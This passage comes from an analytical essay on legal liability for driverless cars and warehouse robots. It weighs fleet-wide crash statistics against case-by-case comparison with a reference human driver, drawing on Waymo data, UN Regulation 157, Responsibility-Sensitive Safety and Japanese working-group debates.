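The lower end is about 0.6. Dividing both ends by 58 gives a true rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate, or a reduction of 85% to 99%. Even an 85% reduction easily meets a requirement that the program be twice as safe as humans. The calculation accounts for chance but not for any error in the human rate, which it treats as exact.

### The record of driverless fleets

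Almost all the published evidence concerns Waymo. American operators must report their crashes, but according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they do not have to report their mileage, and only Waymo does so voluntarily. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a crash rate for any other company.

| Source and period | Driverless miles | Harm counted | Waymo and human rates, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
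|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 50 million | Crash that a person might report to police | 1.28 and 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 50 million | Non-fatal injury | 0.28 and 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 0.67 and 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 and 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
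| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 and 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals in Waymo's rows come from the same kind of calculation as above, using Waymo's published totals. They are consistent with the company's earlier peer-reviewed studies. Over 7.1 million miles, its researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, and over 56.7 million miles they found the largest improvement in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

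Insurance claims provide a separate check because they don't depend on what drivers tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for the general driving population, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so much of the difference remains after accounting for older cars.

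Injuries fell partly because many driverless cars were empty and had no occupants to injure. Teoh and colleagues counted crashes involving 64 driverless Waymo cars, 31 of which had nobody inside. Jang estimated the effect across all operators. People were hurt in 66% of the sample's crashes with human drivers and 28% of the driverless ones. Among driverless cars with someone aboard, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its airbag figures show a similar improvement. That answers the objection well for Waymo's overall record, but a court using injury rates should still know how many of the cars were empty.

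Counting every crash also includes many that the software could hardly have prevented. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of those 64 crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles at a rate 91% below that of human drivers, but this figure is based on only two crashes. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though the interval for that result just includes no difference. If the software braked abruptly enough to provoke such collisions, the design would be partly responsible for them. Jang looked for signs of such braking in how the cars were moving at impact and found none.

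A weakness of nearly all this research, including the independent work, is that it relies on crash descriptions written by the company that might have to pay. Jang used a language model to sort these descriptions and checked its answers against the recorded points of contact. Of 26 crashes in which the contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, the model identified only 7, because it tended to follow the operator's wording. Claimants would be wise to ask for the sensor logs as well.

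### Risks that a good average conceals

Suppose human drivers injure 100 people a year in a city, including 5 children outside schools, and a driverless fleet covering the same miles injures 20 people, including 10 children outside schools. The fleet causes one-fifth as many injuries overall but twice as many to those children. Under Geistfeld's test, its manufacturer has met its design duty unless a child's lawyer can show that the company deliberately favoured its passengers.

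Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, think "safer than a human driver" is too crude a standard. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, they call it risk transfer when total risk goes down but some people's risk goes up. A related essay, *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, lists possible "risk hot spots" for computer drivers, including breaking traffic laws, hitting children or construction workers unusually often, and driving into floodwater. The industry already uses the same idea in its own favour when it advertises that computers do not drive drunk, since drunk driving is a hot spot for humans.

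Calculating separate accident rates for the groups and places that cause concern works if there are enough crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had a slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists than human drivers did, with a rate ratio of 1.19. But that ratio came from three crashes, and the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars could have been much safer or much more dangerous. The early figure was probably noise, since Waymo's later data, which count only crashes with injuries, show 9 involving cyclists when 65 would be expected at the human rate.

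A smaller group may never produce enough data. Waymo breaks down its results by city, harm and type of crash, and none of those categories isolates children near schools. Even a whole city can have too few crashes to judge. In Austin, the IIHS study found a rate 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes. In San Francisco it found a 35% reduction based on 25 crashes, and a 95% interval around that figure runs from about 4% to 58%. So the fleet clearly passed the test of being twice as safe across four cities, but it had not clearly passed in San Francisco, at least for crashes of all severities.

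Dividing the data also creates false alarms. If a lawyer tests twenty groups at the 95% level, on average one will look abnormal by chance. Courts could reduce the problem by requiring claimants to explain, before they search the data, why a group might be at special risk. A claimant could easily give such an explanation in the case of a girl hidden behind a parked Chevrolet outside a school.

Some objections to averages would remain even with better subgroup data, because software can be safer for every group and still make an elementary mistake in one accident. The Japanese legal scholar Tomotaka Fujita has analysed this conflict.

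### New versions and new products

A design-defect claim concerns the software version that was driving at the time of the accident, but Waymo's figures combine all its driverless miles since 2020. Waymo says it pools them because smaller samples have less statistical power, and notes that researchers routinely pool several manufacturers' products when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. It adds that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether driverless taxis have made the roads safer. In a design claim, however, a long good record could hide a bad update, or an old failing could count against software that no longer has it.

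Courts can expect useful figures on serious injuries, but not on deaths, for each major software version in a large fleet. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 3.9 million miles a week. If every car received a new version on the same day, the fleet would need to drive about 29 million miles without a serious injury to show that the version's serious-injury rate was at most half the human rate. That would take a little over seven weeks. For fatal crashes, the same test would take about 270 million miles, using the human rate from the IIHS study. That would take well over a year, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then.

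Geistfeld's test relies on data from before the sale, but a new version has no road miles before its release. Makers fill the gap with simulation. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each human driver with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Such results are informative, but they depend on which scenarios the maker chooses and how realistically the simulated road users behave. Waymo bases its judgement that the software is safe enough on a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, rather than on accident rates. It says that its published comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

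Products sold in small numbers may never have a usable accident rate. Suppose the maker of METI's warehouse robot has sold 40 of them, and each travels 10 kilometres a day. After a year without an injury they have covered 146,000 kilometres, which shows only that the true rate is probably below one injury per 49,000 kilometres. There is no obvious human rate to compare it with, because warehouses do not normally record how far their staff push trolleys. If the robot then hits the worker with the stepladder, a court will have to decide the case from what happened in that aisle.

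## Comparing the behaviour with a human driver in the same situation

One way to decide such a case is to ask what a competent person would have done in the machine's place. Under this individual approach, investigators reconstruct where everyone was, how fast they were moving and what was visible. They then work out whether a reference driver in the machine's position would have avoided the accident. If so, the court has a reason to find the software defective, and if not, it has a reason not to.

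Judges and juries are used to comparing a driver's behaviour with what another human driver would have done in the same situation, because courts have long done this in cases about human motorists. The comparison also needs no accident statistics, so it works for a week-old software version or a robot with only 40 units in service.

### A stopping-distance example

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, when a pedestrian steps into its path 36 metres ahead. If the car's speed is *v*, the delay before braking is *t* and the braking rate is *b*, the car stops after a distance of

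*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

At 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the braking itself takes 13.8 metres. The rest depends on the delay.

| Who is driving | Speed | Delay before braking | Stopping distance | Pedestrian at 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver | 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 35 m | Car stops in time |
| Slightly slower driver | 50 km/h | 1.7 s | 37 m | Car hits at 16 km/h |
| Software that takes 1.8 s to classify a pedestrian | 50 km/h | 1.8 s | 39 m | Car hits at 22 km/h |
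| The same software, approaching more slowly | 45 km/h | 1.8 s | 34 m | Car stops in time |

When the pedestrian is between about 35 and 39 metres away, the attentive driver stops in time and the software does not, which counts against the software. Both cars hit the pedestrian at shorter distances and stop in time at longer ones.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of reference driver. A driver who takes longer than 1.6 seconds to react hits a pedestrian 36 metres away, so two experts who disagree by a fifth of a second can reach opposite conclusions. The last row shows that approach speed matters as well as reaction time, because software that reacted slowly would have been good enough if the car had been travelling 5 km/h slower.

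### Who would use the comparison, and why

Michitaro Urakawa, a Japanese legal scholar, set out a version of this method in 2017. As METI summarises it, investigators would use the car's event data recorder to find out how quickly the car reacted to the danger. They would then compare that with the reaction time of an "average natural person driver" to see which of the two could have foreseen and avoided the accident. The method still needs statistics, but on drivers' reaction times rather than on accidents. One reason METI gives for judging safety this way is that consumers expect a car to cope with the danger in front of it, however well it has driven elsewhere.

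In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Philip Koopman and William Widen, the critics of average risk figures, propose using the comparison in negligence law. The law would treat the software as a "Computer Driver", and a jury could find this fictional driver negligent whenever its behaviour "failed to imitate or exceed the level of care" expected of an attentive and unimpaired human in similar circumstances. The manufacturer would pay, because it is the party that can make the software safer. Koopman and Widen also set out how to share the blame when a computer hands control back to a human shortly before a crash.

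The fiction also has a constitutional purpose. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment, while the states regulate drivers and decide who pays for accidents. Software that drives belongs to both categories. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, warn that if the law treats it only as equipment, the federal government could end up deciding liability. Calling it a driver keeps that decision with the states.

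Allowing negligence claims against a computer driver would help injured people mainly by simplifying the evidence. A design-defect claim may require experts to examine the software and propose a better version. A negligence claim would depend on the same facts as one against a human driver, such as speed, distance and whether the car gave way. The claimant could win without proving a design defect, so this approach does not settle whether the software has one. A court hearing a defect claim could still use the comparison with a human driver as evidence.

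Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, proposes a similar rule out of concern for incentives. In his view, a company that replaces drivers with software can face more liability even though it injures fewer people, because it becomes strictly liable instead of liable only for negligence. Abbott would let the supplier escape strict liability by proving that its machine is safer on average than a person. A court would then ask only whether the machine's act was negligent, regardless of how well the machine was designed. The rule would cover work that a person could have done instead, so it would apply to a driverless taxi's software but not its engine.

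Abbott then argues that once computers drive better than people and are practical to use, the law should hold human drivers to the computer's standard, even if their best efforts fall short of it. He draws an analogy with *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case in which the court rejected the argument that a man of below-average intelligence should not have to meet an ordinary person's standard of care. Eventually the law would compare computers with other computers. By then they would cause so little harm that the rule would mainly affect people who still drove themselves, and would make them almost strictly liable.

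Abbott's premise is weaker for driving software than for products in general. Most disputes about driving software are design claims, where a manufacturer can often already argue that its choices were reasonable. His rule could even leave some manufacturers worse off, because a company that had built the best feasible car would still be liable if the car did something a reasonable driver would not have done.

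### Which human driver?

"The average driver" can mean a driver with the average crash rate, which includes the effects of drink, tiredness and phone use, or a driver who reacts with average speed and skill every time. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) note that the second driver would probably crash much less often than the first, because real drivers' performance varies and they are sometimes distracted or impaired. Urakawa's average driver is closer to the second.

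Courts judge people by what a reasonable driver would have done, not by how the average driver performs, and in practice they have made that standard demanding. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* quotes a 1984 report by the New South Wales Law Reform Commission, which found that in motor accident cases the requirement of fault had "lost a great deal of [its] original meaning". If judges hold motorists liable for small lapses that most people commit, software held to the same standard must drive better than most people do.

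Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a benchmark other than the average driver. It requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase resembles the existing test for careless driving. The Act also has the statistical aim of making British roads safer overall through the use of these vehicles. Ministers are working towards full implementation in the second half of 2027.

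The British principles concern which vehicles the government should authorise, not who pays after a crash. Under an earlier Act, passed in 2018, someone injured by an insured car that was driving itself claims from the car's insurer without having to compare the car with a human driver. The comparison is more likely to matter when the insurer tries to recover the money from the manufacturer, but the Act does not specify how quickly a careful and competent driver reacts.

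Japan has had the same difficulty. Its 2018 safety guidelines say that an automated car must not cause injury accidents that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable within its operational design domain. In May 2024, a Japanese government working group on rules for automated vehicles reported that manufacturers could not tell what they had to do to meet that requirement. It set out four principles:

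- The car obeys traffic law.
- It causes no accident as long as other road users obey the law too.
- When others break the law, it still avoids accidents as far as possible.
- When it cannot avoid an accident, it reduces the harm.

A reference driver is most useful for the third principle, because somebody has to decide what "as far as possible" means when a child runs into the road. The working group wanted numerical standards and suggested basing them on court decisions, traffic statistics and the state of the technology.

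European Union law also leaves the choice of standard open. In *Liability for Harm Caused by the Decision-Making System of Autonomous Vehicles*, Dogan (2026) asks whether the standard should be based on human abilities or on those of a machine with laser sensors, radar and cameras. The EU has had technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022 and amended them in March 2026. A car that is less safe than these rules require is also defective under the new product liability directive.

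### A model driver with fixed reaction times

To compare an automated system with a human driver numerically, engineers need a model of that driver. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, includes one. The regulation covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways while the driver looks away. It originally applied up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the regulation provides its model of a competent and careful driver as guidance on which collisions are preventable.

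In the model, a cut-in becomes dangerous once the other car has drifted more than 0.375 metres sideways. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Deceleration then rises over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If this driver could have avoided the collision, the automated system should avoid it too.

The regulation's driver model was not designed for pedestrians, but it shows how much the choice of driver matters. In the example above, the UN driver would stop in about 33 metres. The software would do worse than that driver whenever the pedestrian was between 33 and 39 metres away, a wider range than with the driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds.

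Fixed reaction times give every expert the same answer, which is valuable in court. But real reaction times vary with the situation, according to Scanlon and colleagues, and people brake more sharply when the danger is more urgent. It is also often unclear when to start timing. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that a danger in ordinary traffic may not appear at a single moment. A driver might see the top of a child's head above a bonnet, then a shoulder, then a foot in the road. Timing from the head instead of the foot could easily change the result by more than the 0.3 seconds that separate the driver and the software in the example.

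A broader UN regulation on automated driving, scheduled for adoption in June 2026, relies mainly on the manufacturer's safety case, audits, tests and monitoring of cars in use, and less on a single model of a human driver.

### Waymo's NIEON model

Waymo built its own reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), to deal with these problems. This driver is sober, alert and always looking at the danger. Its reaction time is based on a theory of surprise. A driver starts with an expectation, for instance that an oncoming car will wait before turning, and acts once enough evidence has built up to abandon it. Analysts mark when the surprising evidence starts and when it is complete, and a statistical model based on recordings of human crashes and near-crashes predicts the reaction time from the interval between them. The predicted reaction time is therefore longer when a danger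 develops gradually than when it appears suddenly.

In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), the model driver reaches its maximum braking of 8.3 m/s² less than 0.3 seconds after it reacts. The researchers also simulate swerves to the left and right. They keep whichever response has the best outcome, although a human driver has to choose without knowing how each one will end.

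Scanlon and colleagues tested the model on the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, that Waymo had already used to test its software. An outside engineering firm, which did not know the purpose of the work, had reconstructed 91 crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and recorder data. The researchers excluded vehicles and roads that did not suit Waymo's system, leaving 39 cases in which its software could replace a driver who had to respond to someone else's surprising move.

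In three of the 39 cases, another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind and no response would have helped. In 20 more, the software avoided the danger by driving cautiously and never needed to brake or swerve hard. The comparison with NIEON uses the other 16, which required emergency action.

| Result in the 16 emergencies | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Estimated reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |
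| Pedestrian, cyclist and head-on crashes prevented, out of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Junction crashes prevented, out of 9 | 5 | 3 |

The software did better mainly because it reacted sooner. All six crashes that the model driver, NIEON, failed to prevent involved a vehicle turning left across another's path, and in three of them NIEON had not started to brake or swerve before the impact. Still, the software's lead was two simulated crashes in one suburb, in a study Waymo ran on its own product. The study is better evidence that the method works than that the software would beat an attentive human in other places or in later versions.

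Waymo also uses NIEON as a pass mark before it releases software. The software must do at least as well as the model driver across a group of similar scenarios, such as conflicts with the same kind of road user. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to require this in every scenario. Software that passed Waymo's test may therefore have done worse than NIEON in the one scenario that concerns an injured person.

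Such a result would not prove negligence either. Both Waymo papers acknowledge that nobody drives like NIEON, because everyone looks away from the road at times. A car that does slightly worse than the model may still react better than a careful person would.

### Speed before the emergency

The NIEON model driver takes over only when the emergency begins, at the speed and position Waymo's software has already set. In one of the Chandler simulations, NIEON had a slightly worse result than the human driver in the real crash, because the software had been driving at the speed limit and the human just below it.

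The same problem affects the Santa Monica crash. Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the girl at 14 mph. If the model works like NIEON, that driver was also doing 17 mph when she appeared, so the comparison shows only that the software braked sooner or harder. The Robot Report adds that outsiders cannot easily check the 14 mph figure because Waymo had not released a video. NHTSA's investigation is broader. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026), the agency planned to examine how Waymo intends its system to behave in and around school zones.

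A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed mattered. At a constant braking rate, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Waymo's car slowed from 17 mph to about 6 mph before it reached the girl. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car that started at

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

If the car had been travelling at 15 mph, the limit in the school zone that ended about 40 feet away, it would probably have stopped before hitting her. This estimate is based on her appearing at the same distance from the car and leaves out the short time brakes take to reach full force.

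Many careful drivers might have chosen the same speed, so this does not prove that 17 mph was careless. To find out, an expert would need to know how fast careful people drive past a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time. Scanlon and colleagues accept that NIEON does not cover this kind of caution and suggest a second reference model for it. For a crash like this one, that model would be more useful to a court than a better estimate of reaction time.

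### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is another set of rules, covering some of what a driver should do before an emergency. Engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care. A car surrounded by traffic cannot stop others from hitting it, so RSS cannot guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. It sets out how a car should drive to avoid causing one. Its five rules are to avoid hitting the car in front, not to cut in recklessly, to treat right of way as something other drivers give, to take care where visibility is limited, and to avoid a crash whenever the car can do so without causing another.

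The first rule gives a minimum following distance *d*:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *w* is the front car's speed. For the rear car, *ρ* is the response time, *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time, and *b* is the gentlest it might brake afterwards. *B* is the hardest the front car might brake. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

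The formula describes a worst case. The front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up until it responds and then brakes only gently. The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while it stops. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s², and the two braking rates are 4 and 8 m/s². Then

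*d* = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 m

An expert can check a recorded following distance against this figure without imagining a human driver. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) lists the attribution of liability among the uses of RSS. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a short gap is dangerous under the rules only if the cars are also too close sideways, so a car alongside in the next lane does not count if it keeps far enough to the side.

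The formula leaves the most disputed choices to whoever picks the numbers. Raising the rear car's assumed minimum braking from 4 to 6 m/s² cuts the minimum distance from 43 to 24 metres. A car following at 30 metres would therefore break the rule at 4 m/s² but comply at 6. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes these numbers as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". Very cautious values would produce cars that hold up traffic and annoy other drivers. A court that adopted a manufacturer's values would let the manufacturer decide how careful it had to be.

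*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman and colleagues, 2019) points out that the calculation needs correct measurements, and that two cars can both follow the rules and still end up in danger when the road changes. Suppose the rear car in the example reaches ice and can brake at only 2 m/s², while the front car is on dry road. The formula then requires about 101 metres, so a car following at 43 metres is much too close. A car that always kept a distance safe for ice would be impractical on dry roads.

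The proofs of safety also depend on which events they exclude. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) gives an example with two cars in a single lane, which has to assume that no comet hits them. That assumption is easy to accept, but the Santa Monica case would depend on a similar one about pedestrians. Traffic has to crawl past every school if the rule assumes that a child may run out from behind any stopped car, while 17 mph may be acceptable if it assumes that children walk. RSS requires care where the view is blocked, but society still has to decide how much care.

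### Machines with no human counterpart

The comparison is harder when people have never done the machine's job in the same way. For its warehouse robot, METI suggests a forklift driver as the nearest equivalent. A court would ask whether it was highly probable that a forklift driver would have avoided the accident, or highly probable that nobody could have.

METI applies this comparison to three collisions. In the one where the robot miscalculated its stopping distance, a forklift driver might have seen the worker walking slowly into the robot's path and stopped, which would support a finding of defect. In another, a worker with a stepladder stepped out so suddenly that a forklift driver might have hit him too, which would count against a finding of defect.

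In the third collision, the robot brakes late because the warehouse has neglected to clean it and its sensors are dirty. METI considers a comparison with a human driver fundamentally difficult in this case. A fair comparison would need a forklift driver with a dirty windscreen, but nobody can say how dirty the windscreen should be or how the driver would have compensated.

Even in the easier cases, METI treats the forklift as only a rough guide. The two machines are built differently, and warehouses take different precautions around them. A robot may also travel more slowly than a forklift, or work through the night when few people are about. A court that relied on the forklift comparison alone could find that a robot was not defective even though a cheap extra sensor would have prevented the accident.

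### Different mistakes and different abilities

Machines also make mistakes that reaction times do not capture. The Japanese working group describes an American accident of October 2023 in which a collision with another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi. She was trapped under the taxi, which then drove about six metres to reach the roadside, and she was seriously injured. A faster response would not have helped, because the software did not act as though someone was underneath. The individual approach still gives a clear answer, because almost any attentive driver would have stayed still. But a court has to compare all of the driving, not just how quickly the brakes came on.

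Comparison with a human driver can also be too lenient when a machine can do more than a person. Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, think a human driver would probably also have killed the woman in Tempe, because the road was unlit. By that standard, the car did no worse than expected. But its laser sensors work in the dark and gave it the information it needed to stop.

The result depends on what the reference driver can see. A driver relying on human eyesight hits the pedestrian, but one with the car's sensor readings stops in time. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when a car travelling at about 64 km/h, the speed in the Japanese report, would have been roughly 100 metres away. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 49 metres to stop, roughly half that distance.

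Basing the comparison on the car's own sensors seems better for a defect claim, which concerns the safety of the product as built. However, Marchant and Bazzi warn that holding automated cars to a higher standard than human drivers could delay cars that are safer than the ones people drive now. Using the car's own sensors could also expose a manufacturer with excellent sensors to more liability than one with poor sensors. Koopman and Widen's standard would limit the advantage of having poor sensors, because the car would at least have to match an attentive human. METI expects human-operated machines to remain the benchmark for now, though safer automated systems may eventually replace them.

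A further objection is that the comparison leaves out the accidents a machine prevents. The software that needs 1.8 seconds to classify a pedestrian stops in 39 metres, so it hits a pedestrian 36 metres away whom an attentive driver would have avoided. But a driver looking at a phone may take 2.5 seconds to react, and then needs about 48 metres to stop. The software therefore avoids pedestrians at 40 or 45 metres whom that driver would have hit.

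Those pedestrians are unharmed and don't sue, but the person at 36 metres does, and the reference driver in that case never looks at a phone. If distracted drivers are common enough, the software can injure fewer people than human drivers do and its manufacturer can still lose every case of this kind that reaches court.

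## Safer overall, yet at fault in one accident: which answer should count

A court can reach opposite verdicts on the same program, depending on whether it looks at the whole record or at one accident. Tomotaka Fujita, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, set out this conflict for a Japanese government working group in February 2024. Fujita's *The Safety of Automated Driving Programs and the Concept of "Defect"* (2024) describes a program that prevents most of the accidents a human driver could prevent and many that no human could, but very rarely fails where a human would have succeeded. Fujita asks whether those failures make the program defective.

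### A hundred accidents

Suppose human drivers have 100 accidents over a certain distance. Over the same distance, the program prevents 70 of them: 60 that came from careless driving and 10 that no human could have avoided. The other 30 still happen, because neither a person nor the program could avoid them. The program also has 3 accidents of its own, in situations a person would have handled safely. The total falls from 100 to 33.

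One way to judge this program is by what Fujita calls a general assessment made before the event, which corresponds to the statistical approach. A court would estimate how well the program prevents accidents overall. If it was significantly safer than a human driver, the court would find no defect, even if the program's driving in one accident would have been negligent in a person. With 33 accidents instead of 100, the program would pass easily, and would also meet Geistfeld's proposed standard of being twice as safe. The court would therefore find no defect in any of the 33 accidents.

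The alternative is to assess each accident individually after it happens. The court would ask whether a human who drove as the car did would have been negligent. It would find a defect in the 3 new accidents and none in the other 30.

So the two approaches disagree about only 3 accidents in 33, but they would disagree about more if the program were weaker. If it prevented the same 70 accidents but caused 60 new ones, the total would be 90. A court satisfied with any improvement on human driving would still find no defect, while a court using the individual approach would find one in each of the 60 new accidents.

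To isolate the problem, Fujita assumes that the law ties liability to a defect, that the user has installed every update and maintained the car, and that the program works as specified, without bugs. Fujita also leaves out any ethical limits on how the program may behave. Real cases will often be easier. According to the Digital Agency's *Minutes of the Fourth Meeting* (2024), Goto, a member of the working group, thought Fujita had probably picked the hardest case and expected some accidents to come from simple programming mistakes.

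### Who would be left without a claim

Fujita focuses mainly on Japan's Automobile Liability Security Act, which covers deaths and injuries on the road. The "operator" (whoever uses the car for their own benefit, usually its owner) must pay unless they can prove that they and the driver took due care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no structural defect or malfunction. When nobody is driving, there is no driver's carelessness to examine, so the result can depend on what "defect" means. Fujita sees a similar problem in the Product Liability Act. That Act judges a product as it was when delivered, but Fujita does not think this alone commits courts to the statistical approach.

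The individual approach in effect makes the operator guarantee how the program drives, even in situations where the operator is entitled to rely on it. The statistical approach may leave people with no one to claim against when they are hurt by driving that would have made a human liable. Fujita doubts that the public would accept that result.

The wording of the Automobile Liability Security Act makes that gap narrower than it looks. To avoid liability, an operator has to prove all three defences, and Fujita sets aside the one about fault by the victim or a third party because automation does not affect it. If a car hits a blameless pedestrian and nobody else is involved, the operator cannot prove that defence, so on a literal reading the pedestrian can still claim even if the car had no defect. The gap matters more when the victim was partly to blame, for instance by crossing against the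 lights. A careless human driver would normally still owe that person reduced damages, but the operator of a car without a defect might owe nothing.

The gap is wider for property damage, which the Act does not cover. If a driverless car knocks down a wall, the wall's owner has to prove negligence or a product defect. Goto thought this less serious than it sounds, since most of the property that cars hit is other cars and buildings, which owners can insure, while pedestrians rarely buy insurance against being hit by a car.

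### Incentives to deploy and to improve

Fujita worries that the individual approach could discourage people, particularly private owners, from using automated cars. The worry is reasonable for owners, who did not write the program and cannot correct its driving. It is weaker for the manufacturer, because in the example human drivers would have been at fault in 60 accidents and the program is at fault in 3, a 95% fall in the number of accidents that lead to liability.

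The manufacturer may still object that it now pays all 3 bills, whereas the 60 used to be spread among many drivers and their insurers. It also receives nothing directly for the accidents it prevents. But safer cars should cost less to insure, and buyers should be willing to pay more for them, so the manufacturer may recover part of the benefit through the price.

The approaches also differ in whether they reward further improvement once the program is on the road. The table covers cases where the program remains safer than human drivers and victims or their insurers can prove their claims. It adds strict liability, under which the maker pays whether or not there was a defect.

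| Rule | Accidents the maker pays for | Does the maker save damages by preventing one of the 3? | Does it save damages by preventing one of the 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical approach | 0 | No | No |
| Individual approach | 3 | Yes | No |
| Strict liability for the maker | 33 | Yes | Yes |

Under the statistical approach, a maker that has passed the test pays no less in damages if it fixes even an elementary mistake, though concern for its reputation and pressure from its regulator may still lead it to do so. The individual approach gives the maker a reason to eliminate the 3 accidents but not to go beyond human ability. If a better sensor could prevent 10 of the 30, fitting it would not reduce the damages the maker pays.

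Members of the working group similarly warned, according to its May 2024 report, that manufacturers have less reason to invest in anything safer than the official standard if meeting it usually protects them from liability. Others replied that the government could tighten the standards over time or use criminal penalties. Courts might also expect more than the minimum where most of the industry already exceeds it.

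### Equal treatment and safety approval

A pedestrian hit in one of the 3 accidents has the same injuries as someone hit by a careless human driver, and the car did the same thing in both cases. It is hard to explain to that pedestrian why only the other victim receives damages. METI's *Secretariat Briefing for the Third Meeting* (2025) records a related objection, that statistical safety is difficult to treat as an absolute standard because consumers are concerned with the particular danger.

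A supporter of the statistical approach can reply that the program is much safer for pedestrians as a group. Someone who did not know which accident they might be in would choose the street with 33 accidents over the street with 100. That is a strong argument for allowing the program on the road, but it does not show that the 3 victims should bear their own losses. A government can license the program because it prevents so many accidents and still make someone pay for the ones a person would have avoided.

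Consistency with safety approval is a better argument for the statistical approach. Regulators have to approve a car before anyone knows which accidents it will have, so they too judge its overall safety. Fujita notes that the two assessments would be similar but would not always give the same result. If courts use a completely different method, a manufacturer can satisfy the regulator and still have little idea which accidents it will have to pay for.

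The working group largely accepted this point. It warns in its report that judging a program's driving afterwards as if a human had done it could make liability less predictable and hinder the use of automated cars. If a car was performing to the official safety standards when it crashed, the group expects courts to give this proper weight and thinks they will be more likely to find no defect and no negligence in the design. If it was not, the ordinary rules apply.

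Meeting the standards would not guarantee the maker protection. The group accepts that technical progress or industry practice might show that the maker could still have foreseen and avoided an accident. The maker might then be negligent for not acting on its own initiative, or the transport ministry might be negligent for not updating the standards.

This compromise depends heavily on how the government writes the standards. If a standard only repeats the group's principle of avoiding accidents as far as possible, each of the 3 accidents is evidence that the car failed to meet it, and the court returns to the individual approach. With a numerical standard, such as a minimum braking performance when a pedestrian appears at a given distance, the maker could check compliance before selling the car, but the standard cannot cover every situation in which a person would have done better.

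### Comparing one warehouse before and after

For warehouse robots, METI suggests an intermediate option in which a court would compare the warehouse's past accident rate for similar work with the rate per operating hour after the robot was introduced. A purely statistical approach would instead compare the accident rate of all the maker's robots with the rate at conventional worksites generally. METI calls the intermediate option eclectic because it is still statistical but pays more attention to the circumstances of the case.

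Comparing safety within the claimant's warehouse avoids one weakness of a general average. Warehouses differ in layout, traffic and training, so a robot that is safe in most of them may be dangerous in one with narrow aisles. But the court would still be judging a series of accidents rather than the one that injured the claimant. A robot that prevented ten collisions in that warehouse and then caused one through a basic error would still look safe.

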